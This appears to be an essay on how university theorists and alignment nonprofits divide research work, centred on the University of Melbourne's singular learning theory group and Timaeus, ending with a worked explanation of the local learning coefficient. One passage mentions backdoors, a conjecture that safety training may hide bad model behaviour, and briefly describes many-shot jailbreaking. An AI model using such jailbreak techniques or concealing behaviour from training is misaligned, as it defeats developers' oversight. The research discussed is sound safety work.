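# University theorists and nonprofit engineers in AI alignment research

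## What each side supplies, and why they pair up

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. The field's theorists are mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists, many of them at universities, who work out on paper how a system that learns from data ought to behave. Testing whether a real neural network behaves as the mathematics implies requires writing a good deal of software and running it on expensive machines. Since 2017, several nonprofit organisations have done that work for academic theorists or alongside them.

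In the simplest case, a mathematics professor with three doctoral students has a theorem. It implies that a certain number, computed from a neural network while it trains, will change sharply whenever the network acquires a new skill. A student can check this on a toy network in about a week. To check it on a language model, someone has to train the model, save hundreds of copies along the way, write code that estimates the number for each copy, and work out whether an odd reading comes from the theorem or from a bug. A nonprofit elsewhere has no theorem, but it has two people who do this work for a living and a budget for GPUs, the processors on which most such models train.

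Those two people are research engineers, employed to build and run machine-learning experiments and the software behind them. Their budget pays for compute, which is processor time, mostly on GPUs, for training models and running experiments on them. Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks, described the job fairly in a September 2025 advertisement for a research engineer. The engineer would maintain the experimental software, scale experiments up to models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and "translate theoretical insights into empirical research tools".

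### What a university gives a theorist, and what it makes hard

Tenure, a permanent appointment, lets a professor spend years on a definition that may come to nothing. Universities also have doctoral students, who stay for several years to earn a degree that a nonprofit cannot award, and seminars where other researchers criticize the work. These advantages matter more for theory than for experiment, because a proof needs little besides time and people who can find the mistake in it. Nonprofits also depend on universities to train researchers. Resolution, the large alignment nonprofit into which Timaeus merged in 2026, wrote at its launch that it did not plan to recruit or develop people who still needed substantial mentorship, and admitted that this might hurt their prospects.

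Professors have less free time than tenure suggests. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, describe researchers who double as budget planners, project managers and compliance officers. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, so an award now takes more than five proposals on average, up from about four. The odds differ for Australian and British professors, but the work of applying is much the same.

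Hiring an engineer is harder still. In a grant proposal, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI, 2017), a nonprofit that supports university researchers, argued that a small organisation can try several contractors on short projects, typically for two months, and keep the good ones, whereas a large institution finds this much harder. Its funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), also reported the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend flexibly on technical and support staff. These claims come from the organisation that sought the grant and the one that gave it. Neither published hiring times for the two kinds of employer, so the size of the gap is unknown.

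BERI's second point, about careers, seems stronger. Reproducing someone else's result or turning an algorithm into usable software does little for a young academic, who needs papers, but it is a respectable achievement for an engineer who may later work in industry. A doctoral student who spends a year on a good sampling library has probably made a poor career move, even if the lab needed the library. Publication figures fit this. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that only 1.5% of the several thousand papers they classified, all on large general-purpose AI models and from leading conferences, contributed toolkits or software infrastructure.

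### Compute on campus

University researchers can use only a few GPUs at a time, usually after a wait. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines, and 66% rated their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One respondent reported waits of up to two or three days before a job could start. Such waits especially slow exploratory work, where each run depends on the result of the last. At that rate, ten sequential runs would spend three to four weeks in the queue. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, so it may overrepresent dissatisfied researchers. But *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US workshop report, also describes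 a system of allotted hours and queues that often causes significant delays.

Later figures show better hardware at a similar scale. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the hardware details reported in papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two GPUs and only 11.7% used nine or more. These figures include papers from companies.

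The University of Melbourne, whose mathematicians worked with Timaeus, is well equipped by these standards. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet et al., 2025) reports that the university's cluster had 408 GPUs in October 2024, but the whole university shares them. The institutions surveyed averaged 355 GPUs per thousand active users, or roughly one for every three. Clusters grow through expensive upgrades. The University of Utah spent $2.15 million on 80 high-end GPUs, the largest single upgrade of its kind in its computing centre's history.

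The shortage of compute may hold theorists back less than the complaints suggest. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in GPU capability went with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking among papers of the same topic and year. But citations are a poor proxy for whether an experiment tested a theory, and the GPU measure leaves out how long the GPUs ran. In *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked more than 500 US researchers what they would spend the extra money on first if their project's budget doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would buy compute. The answers date from 2022, before much of the field turned to language models, and the heaviest users of compute were already more worried about compute than the other respondents.

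Prices support the same conclusion for small experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that owning a machine with eight A100s, a common research GPU, costs under $200,000, about what Timaeus offered its best-paid recruits for a year's work in 2026. Reserving an equivalent machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. A nonprofit that rents therefore pays much more in exchange for being able to start at once and stop when the project ends.

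Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training on four A100s would take 18 days for a model of one billion parameters and 170 days for one of 6.9 billion. Experiments on a model that somebody else has trained need far less compute, but most respondents couldn't run even those at 100 billion parameters.

### Engineers' pay and the nonprofit's weaknesses

Job advertisements only partly support the usual account that universities are bound to their salary scales while nonprofits pay the market rate. The University of Melbourne's *Research Software Engineer, Climate Modelling* is a useful comparison because it calls for similar skills, though in another discipline. Among nonprofits, Timaeus advertised again in April 2026, and the Center for AI Safety and Transluce have each listed a *Research Engineer* post. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) and OpenAI's *Researcher,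 Alignment* set the upper end of the pay range.

| Employer | Type | Advertised annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne | University | A$125,191–135,504 plus 17% pension contribution | Mid-2026 |
| Timaeus | Nonprofit | US$70,000–140,000 | September 2025 |
| Timaeus | Nonprofit | US$80,000–200,000 | April 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | US$140,000–200,000 | Undated |
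| Transluce | Nonprofit | US$250,000–500,000 | Mid-2026 |
| Anthropic | Company | US$350,000 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Company | US$295,000–500,000 plus equity | Mid-2026 |

At 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, the Melbourne post pays about US$88,000–95,000 before the pension contribution, which is well inside both of Timaeus' ranges. A junior engineer in Melbourne might have earned as much from the university. Timaeus could pay a senior person more, but even the top of its 2026 range, which included a 25% bonus for working at one of its hubs, was less than three-fifths of Anthropic's. Transluce shows that a nonprofit can match the companies' pay if its donors allow it. For the Melbourne pairing, at least, pay explains less than one might expect, so the nonprofit's advantage must lie mainly in full-time staff, speed and freedom to choose whom to hire. In its April 2026 hiring round, for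 example, Timaeus closed its first review of applications on 30 April, planned to make its first offers by late May and wanted people to start in June or sooner.

Universities, however, offer more job security. The University of Melbourne offered its engineer a fixed term of three years. In January 2026, Timaeus' *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles* offered hourly contracts that depended on particular grants of six months to a year, with no promise of work afterwards. Larger nonprofits still have some of this insecurity. Resolution began with a grant of up to $160 million, but *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as its only initial funder.

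Some groups are not legal entities and rely on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charity status. The alignment group CARMA, for example, describes itself in its *Research Engineer* advertisement as a project of Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a US charity. A fiscal sponsor helps a project start quickly but doesn't make its next grant more likely.

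Nonprofits also struggle to hire senior theorists, since few professors will give up tenure for an employer with only a year's funding. Timaeus's April advertisement included a fellowship for tenured faculty who wanted to contribute while keeping their university posts. This is a smaller version of the same arrangement, in which the university employs the theorist and the nonprofit gets some of their theoretical work.

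### Three forms of the arrangement

In the loosest form, *lent engineers*, a nonprofit employs the engineers and a university lab decides what they work on. BERI did this for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with a grant of $403,890 from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and a further $250,000 for machine-learning engineers. The nonprofit has no research programme of its own, and in principle the engineers can move to another lab when the work ends.

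A *partner organisation* has its own staff, managers and research plans, and writes papers with the academic lab. The main example is Timaeus, which launched in 2023 to work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. The organisation and the lab can each decide which experiment comes next, and they may disagree.

A *founded organisation* is set up to build what a professor's theory describes, so nobody has to persuade its engineers to care about the theory. One example is LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. The risk is that the staff of such an organisation have little reason to doubt the theory.

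### Two hypotheses

The argument for splitting the work is the usual one for specialisation. A theorist who spends a month repairing training code loses a month of theory and probably repairs the code badly. An engineer who already knows the tools does the job in days, and the next project can reuse the code. Each employer also offers the rewards its own people want, with universities providing papers and degrees and nonprofits providing salaries and working software. If this hypothesis is right, theorists who work with engineers should get answers sooner and try more ideas, including some too risky for a student to base a thesis on.

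The opposing hypothesis is that the two sides' work becomes disconnected. Suppose the professor's theorem concerns a limit of infinite data, and the engineers can measure only a rough stand-in for the number in it. They measure it on ever larger models, because they are good at this and funders like to see it. The plots are interesting, but none could have counted against the theorem. Meanwhile, the professor extends the theorem to a more general class of models, which mathematicians admire but no experiment needs. Both sides publish more than they would have alone and cite each other, but neither learns much from the other.

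Resolution's founders made a related argument for putting everyone in one organisation. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months, and very capable AI arrives within a few years, there is time for only a handful of exchanges. Their argument should be discounted somewhat, because they had in mind groups with different research agendas and were defending an organisation they had just started. Six-month gaps would matter more for a theorist and an engineer working on the same problem, who need to talk more often. But they can talk every day even with different employers, and some pairs do.

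### Four signs of integration

The hypotheses differ on integration, the degree to which theory decides which experiments people run and the results change the theory. Four signs help outsiders judge it.

One test is whether somebody stated a prediction in a dated paper, talk or post before the experiment. The prediction also has to rule something out. "The number will change during training" rules out almost nothing, while "the number will rise before the error falls" could turn out to be false. An explanation written after seeing the plot may still be right, but people can use a flexible theory to explain nearly any plot.

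Another standard is whether an experiment ever led the theorists to change the theory, perhaps by adopting a new definition, dropping an assumption or giving up a conjecture. This one is harder to meet, because a group can test predictions for years and blame each failure on noisy measurement.

Idea-to-test time is the time between stating a theoretical claim and having an experiment that bears on it. Publication dates measure this only roughly, since papers appear months after the work. Authors surveyed by Hao and colleagues reported a median of 123 days for a whole project and a mean of about 161. A first test within four or five months is therefore ordinary for the field, while a two-year wait is slow.

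The last sign is whether the same people did both the theory and the experiments, which author lists and contribution statements partly reveal. Overlap suggests that ideas moved easily between the two, but if a doctoral student both proved the lemma and ran the code, the credit may belong almost entirely to the student rather than to the division of labour.

### Why speed is hard to prove

None of these signs shows that an arrangement made research *faster*. To show that, one would need to know what the professor and the three students would have done without the nonprofit, which nobody can observe. Comparing their lab with others does not solve the problem, because funders choose groups that already look promising. Comparing the lab before and after the arrangement does not solve it either, because work on a new theory often speeds up anyway once the first definitions are in place.

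The people who paid for these arrangements did not try very hard to find out whether the help improved the research. Open Philanthropy said openly that it based its decision to give $250,000 for engineers at Berkeley on conversations with professors and students. BERI planned to track researchers' satisfaction and perhaps the hours it saved them, and to share the numbers only with funders. The hours saved would be a useful measure of the help, but would reveal little about the findings. Because BERI takes applications from university groups in rounds, it could run a better test by choosing at random among those it finds about equally deserving, then comparing the work of the chosen and unchosen groups a few years later.

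Resolution reports that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, have improved rapidly since late 2025, and it considers automated experiments feasible as a result. By April 2026, Timaeus was telling applicants that its main bottleneck had moved from carrying out the work to checking and supervising what AI assistants produced. If a pairing produced results faster in 2026 than in 2024, the reason may therefore be its engineers or the tools. A professor whose students had learned to direct the same tools might have caught up without a nonprofit.

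## Melbourne and Timaeus: who did what, 2023 to early 2025

Daniel Murfet, whose group at the University of Melbourne supplied the theory for this partnership, spent most of his career outside artificial intelligence. He is an algebraic geometer, meaning he studies the shapes that polynomial equations define, and he had also worked on string theory and logic. In episode 31 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about the risks of AI, he said he changed direction because of the Go-playing program AlphaGo and early evidence that neural networks improve predictably with scale. He suspected there was a deep reason for this, and he wanted to know whether his own mathematics could uncover it.

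Murfet came to the subject through singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. At first Murfet didn't believe geometry could help with statistics, and he put Watanabe's book away. When he returned to SLT, few people worked on it apart from Watanabe, his students and some collaborators, mostly in Japan. Murfet began working on it with a few students of his own and with Susan Wei, a statistician at Melbourne.

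Murfet began to consider alignment because Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, kept emailing him to ask what SLT could contribute to it. Murfet overlooked the first email and eventually replied that he didn't think SLT was useful for alignment. The alignment papers he could follow as a mathematician seemed far from statistics. He reconsidered after reading more and after many conversations, especially with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, his former master's student. He also had a more personal reason. He had thought of mathematics as a long collective effort to which he added a little, and that seemed less worthwhile if a machine would soon do the same work for a few cents' worth of electricity.

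In SLT, a Bayesian learner can pass through distinct phases as it sees more data. By mid-2023 Murfet had sketched a plan to look for similar phases in the training of neural networks, much as a developmental biologist follows an embryo. This plan became developmental interpretability, the study of a network's internal structure through the stages in which it forms during training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the agenda on 12 July, with Murfet among its four authors. The people who went on to run the nonprofit thus contributed first by asking a question persistently, and later through engineering.

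### The launch in October 2023

Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden wrote the agenda. They asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, and credited Murfet with proposing developmental interpretability first. They had already run a summit on SLT and alignment for about 40 people in person and 140 online. They wanted six months, with their output measured in papers, to find out whether the agenda was viable, since nobody knew how often the phases in SLT had a counterpart in real training runs.

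Timaeus launched in late October with $142,000 from this appeal. Hoogland (2026) lists payments of $144,650 on the site, including a late $3,000, which explains why Timaeus later gave its initial budget as $145,000. One donation accounted for $100,000 of the total. The charity Ashgro was its fiscal sponsor. In its announcement, Timaeus promised a "full stack" approach, from pure mathematics to machine-learning experiments. It said it could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024.

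The Melbourne side consisted of Murfet, Wei and five doctoral students: Edmund Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani, who was also enrolled in Paris. At Timaeus, Hoogland was executive director and van Wingerden ran operations and finances. Both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Hoogland had co-founded a health-technology company, and van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach while finishing his doctorate, and two research assistants, George Wang and Sai Niranjan, were about to start. Nobody had the title of engineer. Several collaborators belonged to neither side, including Farrugia-Roberts, then at a Cambridge lab, and the independent researchers Liam Carroll, Jake Mendel and Zach Furman.

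Murfet's role is less clear. In one version of the announcement, Timaeus listed him first in a core team of four, as research director, and planned to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety with him and his Melbourne colleagues. In another version, Timaeus described him as the mathematician who had established the research agenda it was contributing to, which makes him sound more like an outside scientist. By February 2024, Timaeus counted three core members and called Murfet's group a collaborator. A year later, however, it said it had started as a team of four, which probably includes him. He seems to have set much of the scientific direction while the university paid his salary.

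In the comments under the announcement of Timaeus, a reader asked what the new organisation needed besides money. Murfet replied that he knew how to supervise students and run an academic group, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem". He wanted advice on running a distributed research group and on balancing fundamental research with product development. He was asking colleagues at the university, but Timaeus was not a purely academic organisation and "their experience does not cover all the hard parts". Nobody in the core team seems to have run a research nonprofit before, whereas the usual argument for dividing the work between university and nonprofit assumes that each side already knows its half of the job.

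### Growth, and what the engineers were for

Four months after the launch, Timaeus had six people: the three core members, two research assistants and a research lead. It was short of compute, money and senior researchers who could choose directions and lead projects. Its funding would run out in October, and it paid well below the usual rates in AI safety. The shortage of senior researchers is the most revealing, because a university is supposed to supply them. Murfet was only one person and had an academic job, and his students were not yet senior researchers.

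Compute was a smaller problem than its place on that list suggests. When Timaeus returned to Manifund in 2024, it asked for $670,000. The budget in its *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* set aside $55,000 of this, about 8%, for compute and $500,000 for researchers, core team and support staff. Timaeus put staff ahead of compute, as did the American researchers in the survey by Gelles and colleagues.

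By then Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and had raised $800,000 since October 2023. At the start of 2025, it reported a team of eight, soon to grow to as many as twelve, and about $2.5 million for the year, roughly seventeen times its first budget.

In early 2025, Timaeus advertised for a research lead, two research scientists and one research engineer. The lead would design new research directions, mentor the others and deal with outside groups. The scientists would run experiments on anything from toy systems with a few hundred parameters to models with billions, and keep a detailed log of the results. The engineer would maintain the shared software. Because running experiments is usually part of a research engineer's job, three of the four posts were at least partly engineering.

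Applicants needed some familiarity with Timaeus's research but no deep knowledge of SLT. That made hiring easier, but it also meant that new recruits might not notice when an experiment was no longer relevant to the theory. Timaeus listed theoretical foundations among its research areas, but none of the duties it described involved proving anything. It was hiring people to use SLT and in practice still depended on Melbourne to extend the theory.

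Applications closed on 13 February for an April start, and candidates did one or two paid four-hour exercises that resembled the job. Later in 2025, Timaeus had its engineers report to van Wingerden, who had moved from operations and finances to become director of engineering. Timaeus therefore had no engineering department with its own head until about two years after the launch. For most of the period covered here, a few researchers and research assistants did the engineering alongside their other work.

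### What the papers record

Author lists are the best evidence of who did what. The partnership's central tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure from SLT of how complex a trained network is. In August 2023, Edmund Lau, Wei and Murfet introduced a way to estimate it. Timaeus staff later joined them for an expanded version, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). Furman and Lau also wrote a short paper together in 2024 on estimating the LLC at larger scale.

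Three other papers applied the LLC. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used it on a very small network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved on to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured individual parts of a transformer in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. A study led by Carroll followed in early 2025 and examined why transformers sometimes learn a general solution and then abandon it.

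The table gives affiliations at the time of each version. For Carroll's paper it uses the author list that Timaeus announced in 2024.

| Paper | Date | Melbourne authors | Timaeus authors | Others | Stated roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, first version | August 2023 | Lau, Wei, Murfet | None | None | – |
| Chen, Lau and colleagues | October 2023 | Chen, Lau, Wei, Murfet | None | Mendel (independent) | Chen and Lau contributed equally |
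| Furman and Lau | Early 2024 | Lau | Furman | None | – |
| Hoogland and colleagues | February 2024 | Wei, Murfet | Hoogland, Wang | Farrugia-Roberts, Carroll (both independent) | Hoogland and Wang led the experiments; Murfet had the main idea and coordinated; Wei advised |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2024 | Murfet | Wang, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Furman | None | – |
| Carroll and colleagues | Early 2025 | Murfet | Hoogland | Carroll (Gradient Institute and Timaeus) | – |
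| Lau and colleagues, expanded version | By 2025 | Lau, Murfet | Furman, Wang | Wei (Monash University) | Lau and Furman contributed equally |

In 2023 the university did nearly all the work. All but one of the people on the first two papers were at Melbourne, and none were at Timaeus. Chen, Lau and colleagues derived the mathematics of their small network and also ran the simulations that tested it. They thanked Hoogland for discussions but worked without nonprofit engineers, and theory and experiment fitted together more closely here than in any other case. An Australian Research Council fellowship paid for part of Wei's time, with help from a Google gift.

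The paper on transformers by Hoogland and colleagues has the clearest record of who did what. According to its contribution statement, Hoogland led the coding, experiments and analysis for one of the two transformers, and Wang did the same for the other. Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts helped with the code, and Farrugia-Roberts later led the writing. Murfet had the original idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages and coordinated the project. Wei advised on technical matters, including the assumptions behind the estimates. This is close to the usual arrangement, since the idea and the mathematical checks came from the university and the experiments from outside it, but according to the statement all the authors regularly discussed every aspect of the work.

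The two models in that paper were tiny, one with about three million parameters and the other with about 50,000. Some of the experiments ran on processors from Google's TPU Research Cloud. Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed could have trained these models. For this paper, at least, Timaeus's compute mattered much less than Hoogland and Wang's ability to spend most of their time on the experiments.

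By October 2024, four of the five authors on the paper by Wang and colleagues worked for Timaeus, and Murfet was the only one from Melbourne. He appears on every paper in the table except Furman and Lau's. The other Melbourne mathematicians appear less and less, so a partnership that began between two groups came to look more like one between Timaeus and Murfet. Gerraty, Hitchcock and Troiani, three of the five doctoral students in the announcement, are on none of these papers, though they may well have been working on theory unrelated to the experiments.

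The experiments changed how the group described its theory. Murfet and the founders had expected to find *phase transitions*, which most people take to mean abrupt changes, but the changes in the transformers were often gradual when measured in training steps. Timaeus argued that they could still be transitions in the Bayesian sense, and started calling them "developmental stages". One can read this as a healthy response to evidence, though it also made the claim easier to satisfy, since a stage doesn't have to begin suddenly.

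Timaeus also did a good deal of work that is not reflected in the author lists of papers. It published a software package for estimating the LLC, with introductory notebooks, and ran a week-long conference in Oxford with academics from four countries. Its staff gave talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In a comment on the 2024 proposal, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, another alignment nonprofit, credited Timaeus with popularising the study of networks throughout training and noted that a team at EleutherAI had begun similar work.

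### The people who moved

The two sides understood each other partly because some people had worked on both. Carroll wrote his master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks under Murfet in 2021, two years before Timaeus was founded. He then worked independently on a grant. According to the Gradient Institute's profile *Liam Carroll*, he later took a research post at the institute, a Sydney nonprofit, and Timaeus jointly funded the post.

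Farrugia-Roberts, who had helped to persuade Murfet that alignment mattered, also studied at Melbourne. His University of Oxford profile, *Matthew.Farrugia Roberts*, lists a period as a research associate at Timaeus before he began a doctorate at Oxford in 2024. Both men helped to write experimental code. They had already learned SLT from the person who was now supplying the ideas, a background that few engineers hired through an open round would have had.

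By November 2025 Lau was a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body rather than a nonprofit, according to the University of Sydney's programme for a series on the mathematics of AI safety. The institute had by then become one of Timaeus's funders. Wei moved to Monash University, also in Melbourne, and remained a co-author on the papers. In about two years, the University of Melbourne lost several of its SLT specialists or came to share them with other organisations. This may have been good for alignment research, but it left fewer people at the university to train new specialists.

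### Did the partnership speed things up?

In its 2024 proposal, Timaeus claimed to have validated a new research direction "on an accelerated time frame". The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because Timaeus noted in its February 2024 report that the first two papers listed for its first four months were mostly or entirely complete before it launched. Those two, the original LLC paper and the study of the small network, contain most of the mathematics on which the rest depends. Wang joined the LLC project only afterwards.

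The founders could still have helped before October 2023. They had been planning the organisation since June, and they ran workshops and talked to the authors throughout. But any help they gave then was as interested outsiders, so it is weak evidence of what a nonprofit with staff and a budget can add.

The transformer paper is a fairer test. Murfet and the founders published their agenda in July 2023, and the paper came out about seven months later, in February 2024. The average idea-to-test time in the survey by Hao and colleagues was a little over five months. Seven months is respectable for a group that was also founding an organisation, raising money and working out how to use a new estimator, but it isn't unusually fast. The paper came out four months after the launch, though some of the work must have started earlier.

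Similarly, a very small team delivered most of what it had promised under the first grant within about half a year. The founders had promised to finish the study of the small network, to analyse a transformer that learns to copy patterns from its input, and to apply several kinds of analysis to a wider range of models. Hoogland reported that the first two were done and called the project a major success. One of the promised analyses, a way of sorting a network's weights by their role in a transition, was still to come.

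Progress in 2024 was slower than planned. In its proposal to Manifund, Timaeus expected to complete two papers "this month", probably July, since it had about six months of funding left, until January 2025. The paper by Wang and colleagues appeared in October, perhaps three months later, and Carroll's appeared in early 2025. Papers often run late, and research can be finished well before the paper is posted, but more staff had not made the schedule reliable.

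Gleave, who gave one of the few outside opinions, was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had assembled a strong team and produced research. But he had not evaluated the research in depth, and he was wary of elegant theories that explain little about real networks. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally about once a month and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office. His comments are good evidence that Timaeus was well run, but they don't show that Melbourne's ideas were tested any sooner as a result.

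### Four planned projects

In August 2026, Hoogland reported what had become of each project from the 2024 proposal. Donors had given $80,680 of the $670,000, about 12%.

Timaeus had wanted to build a test of how a model reaches its answers, as well as whether they are right, and it chose to pursue this project when money fell short. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, it tried to use the LLC to distinguish models that had memorised a benchmark from models that had learned the underlying skill. In early 2025 Hoogland said that the main engineering obstacle was gone and the work would be finished by the end of March. Timaeus never published it. Other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, including item response theory, a statistical method for jointly estimating question difficulty and test-taker ability. Some of what remained went into a later paper on compressing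 models, which the institute funded.

A project on simplicity had a better outcome. It concerned a conjecture that training tends to make simple changes to a model, so safety training might hide a bad behaviour instead of removing it. The conceptual half became a position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, in early 2025. The applied half continued in *Patterning*, a 2026 paper about biases in the reward models that developers use to train language models.

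Timaeus did not carry out the other two plans as first proposed. It had hoped to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input, but it built no detector. Somebody else succeeded with a similar project using a closely related measure. Timaeus also dropped its study of many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model copies them. A 2026 paper took up related questions.

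Hoogland gave two reasons, the missing money and changes of priority, which he considered inevitable in research. The money mattered because Timaeus had wanted $100,000 just to complete the projects that already had some funding, but received less than that in total. A team of six or seven could hardly have run all four projects alongside its existing papers.

Underfunding explains only part of the pattern, though. Other donors came forward, and Timaeus's $2.5 million for 2025 was nearly four times what it had sought for these projects. Some of that money was probably committed to other work, but Timaeus could have revived at least one of the abandoned projects if it had still thought that was the best use of its time. It dropped the jailbreaking study entirely even though the study had partial funding in 2024, while the simplicity project produced two papers with no funding.

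The split between university and nonprofit explains even less. Hoogland described no engineers waiting for a theorem and no mathematicians with predictions that nobody would test, as one would expect if the split had been the main problem. All four projects were applications that Timaeus had chosen, using a tool it already had, and the one it pursued furthest lost much of its value because others got to the ideas first. The division of labour had given Timaeus the means to run such experiments but didn't make it faster than its competitors.

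The split may have done some harm by leaving the work short of senior people. Four new projects needed someone who understood SLT well enough to notice early which of them were worth continuing, and Daniel Murfet, the person best able to do that, had a full-time university job. Timaeus was still advertising for a research lead in February 2025. Murfet left academia around the same time to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

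## From theorem to software: the local learning coefficient

Of the partnership's ideas, the local learning coefficient (LLC) has moved most completely from theory to software. It began as a number in Watanabe's theorems about Bayesian statistics. The Melbourne mathematicians worked out how to estimate it for a single trained network, and Timaeus then built software that runs the estimate on language models.

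### How much room there is near a minimum

A network's loss is its average error on the data, and training changes the parameters to reduce it. In classical statistics, the loss around the best parameters is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so a move in any direction increases the loss. Neural networks rarely have minima like that. In many networks, for instance, halving the weights going into a neuron and doubling the weights coming out leaves the output unchanged. Mathematicians call a minimum *degenerate* when some directions leave the loss unchanged or nearly so.

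SLT measures degeneracy by volume. Take every setting of the parameters near the minimum whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, and λ is the learning coefficient. (The full formula also has a constant factor and sometimes a power of log 1/ε.)

If a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w², w must lie within √ε of zero, so the set has length 2√ε and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. When the tolerance ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first length shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, while the second shrinks only about threefold, from 0.63 to 0.2. The w⁴ minimum is simpler in SLT's sense because it is flatter and leaves more room for error.

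For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d parameters, λ is d/2. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gave the example of a loss with ten parameters that looks like a sum of only eight squares near its minimum. Two parameters are then free, so λ is 4. This means λ behaves like half the number of parameters that matter, and in trained networks that number can be a small fraction of the total. For a network that reads handwritten digits and has 1.9 million parameters, Lau and colleagues estimated λ at about 1,000, compared with more than 930,000 for a bowl-shaped minimum.

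Watanabe's reason for caring about λ was its place in his free energy formula. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible parameters and revises it as examples arrive. The *free energy* of a region of parameters is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. After n examples it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

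where L is the loss at the best point in the region and log is the natural logarithm. At n = 10,000, log n is 9.21. Two regions with equal loss and coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4 would then differ by 2.3 in free energy, which gives the simpler one ten times the weight, other things being equal.

Usually the losses differ too. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only in proportion to log n, so a simple but crude region can be more probable than a complicated, accurate one when there are few examples, and less probable when there are many. The probability moves from one region to the other over a fairly narrow range of n. In SLT, this shift is called a phase transition.

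Watanabe defined λ for the whole parameter space of a model, but an engineer wants to know about one particular trained network. Lau, Wei and Murfet defined a version for this case by restricting the volume and the free energy to a neighbourhood of a single minimum, which is why it is called *local*.

### The estimator, worked by hand

Computing λ exactly requires a technique from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, which is hopeless for most networks. Lau and colleagues used a shortcut that Watanabe had published in 2013. If one weakens the influence of the data by a factor β = 1/log n and averages nL over the resulting distribution, the average approximates the free energy. Subtracting the loss at the minimum and rearranging gives the estimator:

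λ̂ = nβ × (average loss sampled near the trained parameters − loss at those parameters)

If small random changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, the minimum is degenerate and the estimated local learning coefficient is low.

With n = 10,000, β is 0.1086 and nβ is 1,086. For the loss w², the sampler draws w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²), a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), or 0.00046. The average loss equals this variance and the minimum loss is zero, so multiplying their difference by nβ gives exactly 1/2. For w⁴, integration by parts gives an average loss of 1/(4nβ), or 0.00023, and multiplying by nβ gives exactly 1/4. Neither result depends on n. The samples typically lie about 0.02 from the minimum for w² and 0.10 for w⁴.

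In a real network, samples may drift into a different minimum, so Lau and colleagues added a localising term that pulls them towards the trained parameters with strength γ. With γ = 1, the estimates for w² and w⁴ hardly change (0.4998 and 0.247). With γ = 100, the estimate for w² falls only to 0.48, but the one for w⁴ drops from 0.25 to about 0.10. A strong pull distorts the estimate most in flat directions, which are the ones the LLC is meant to measure.

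This modification made the method practical, but Watanabe's theorems do not cover it. They apply to a closed, bounded neighbourhood, whereas the pull only makes distant parameters unlikely. Lau and colleagues conjectured that the modified estimator still gives the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but left the proof for future work.

### From formula to package

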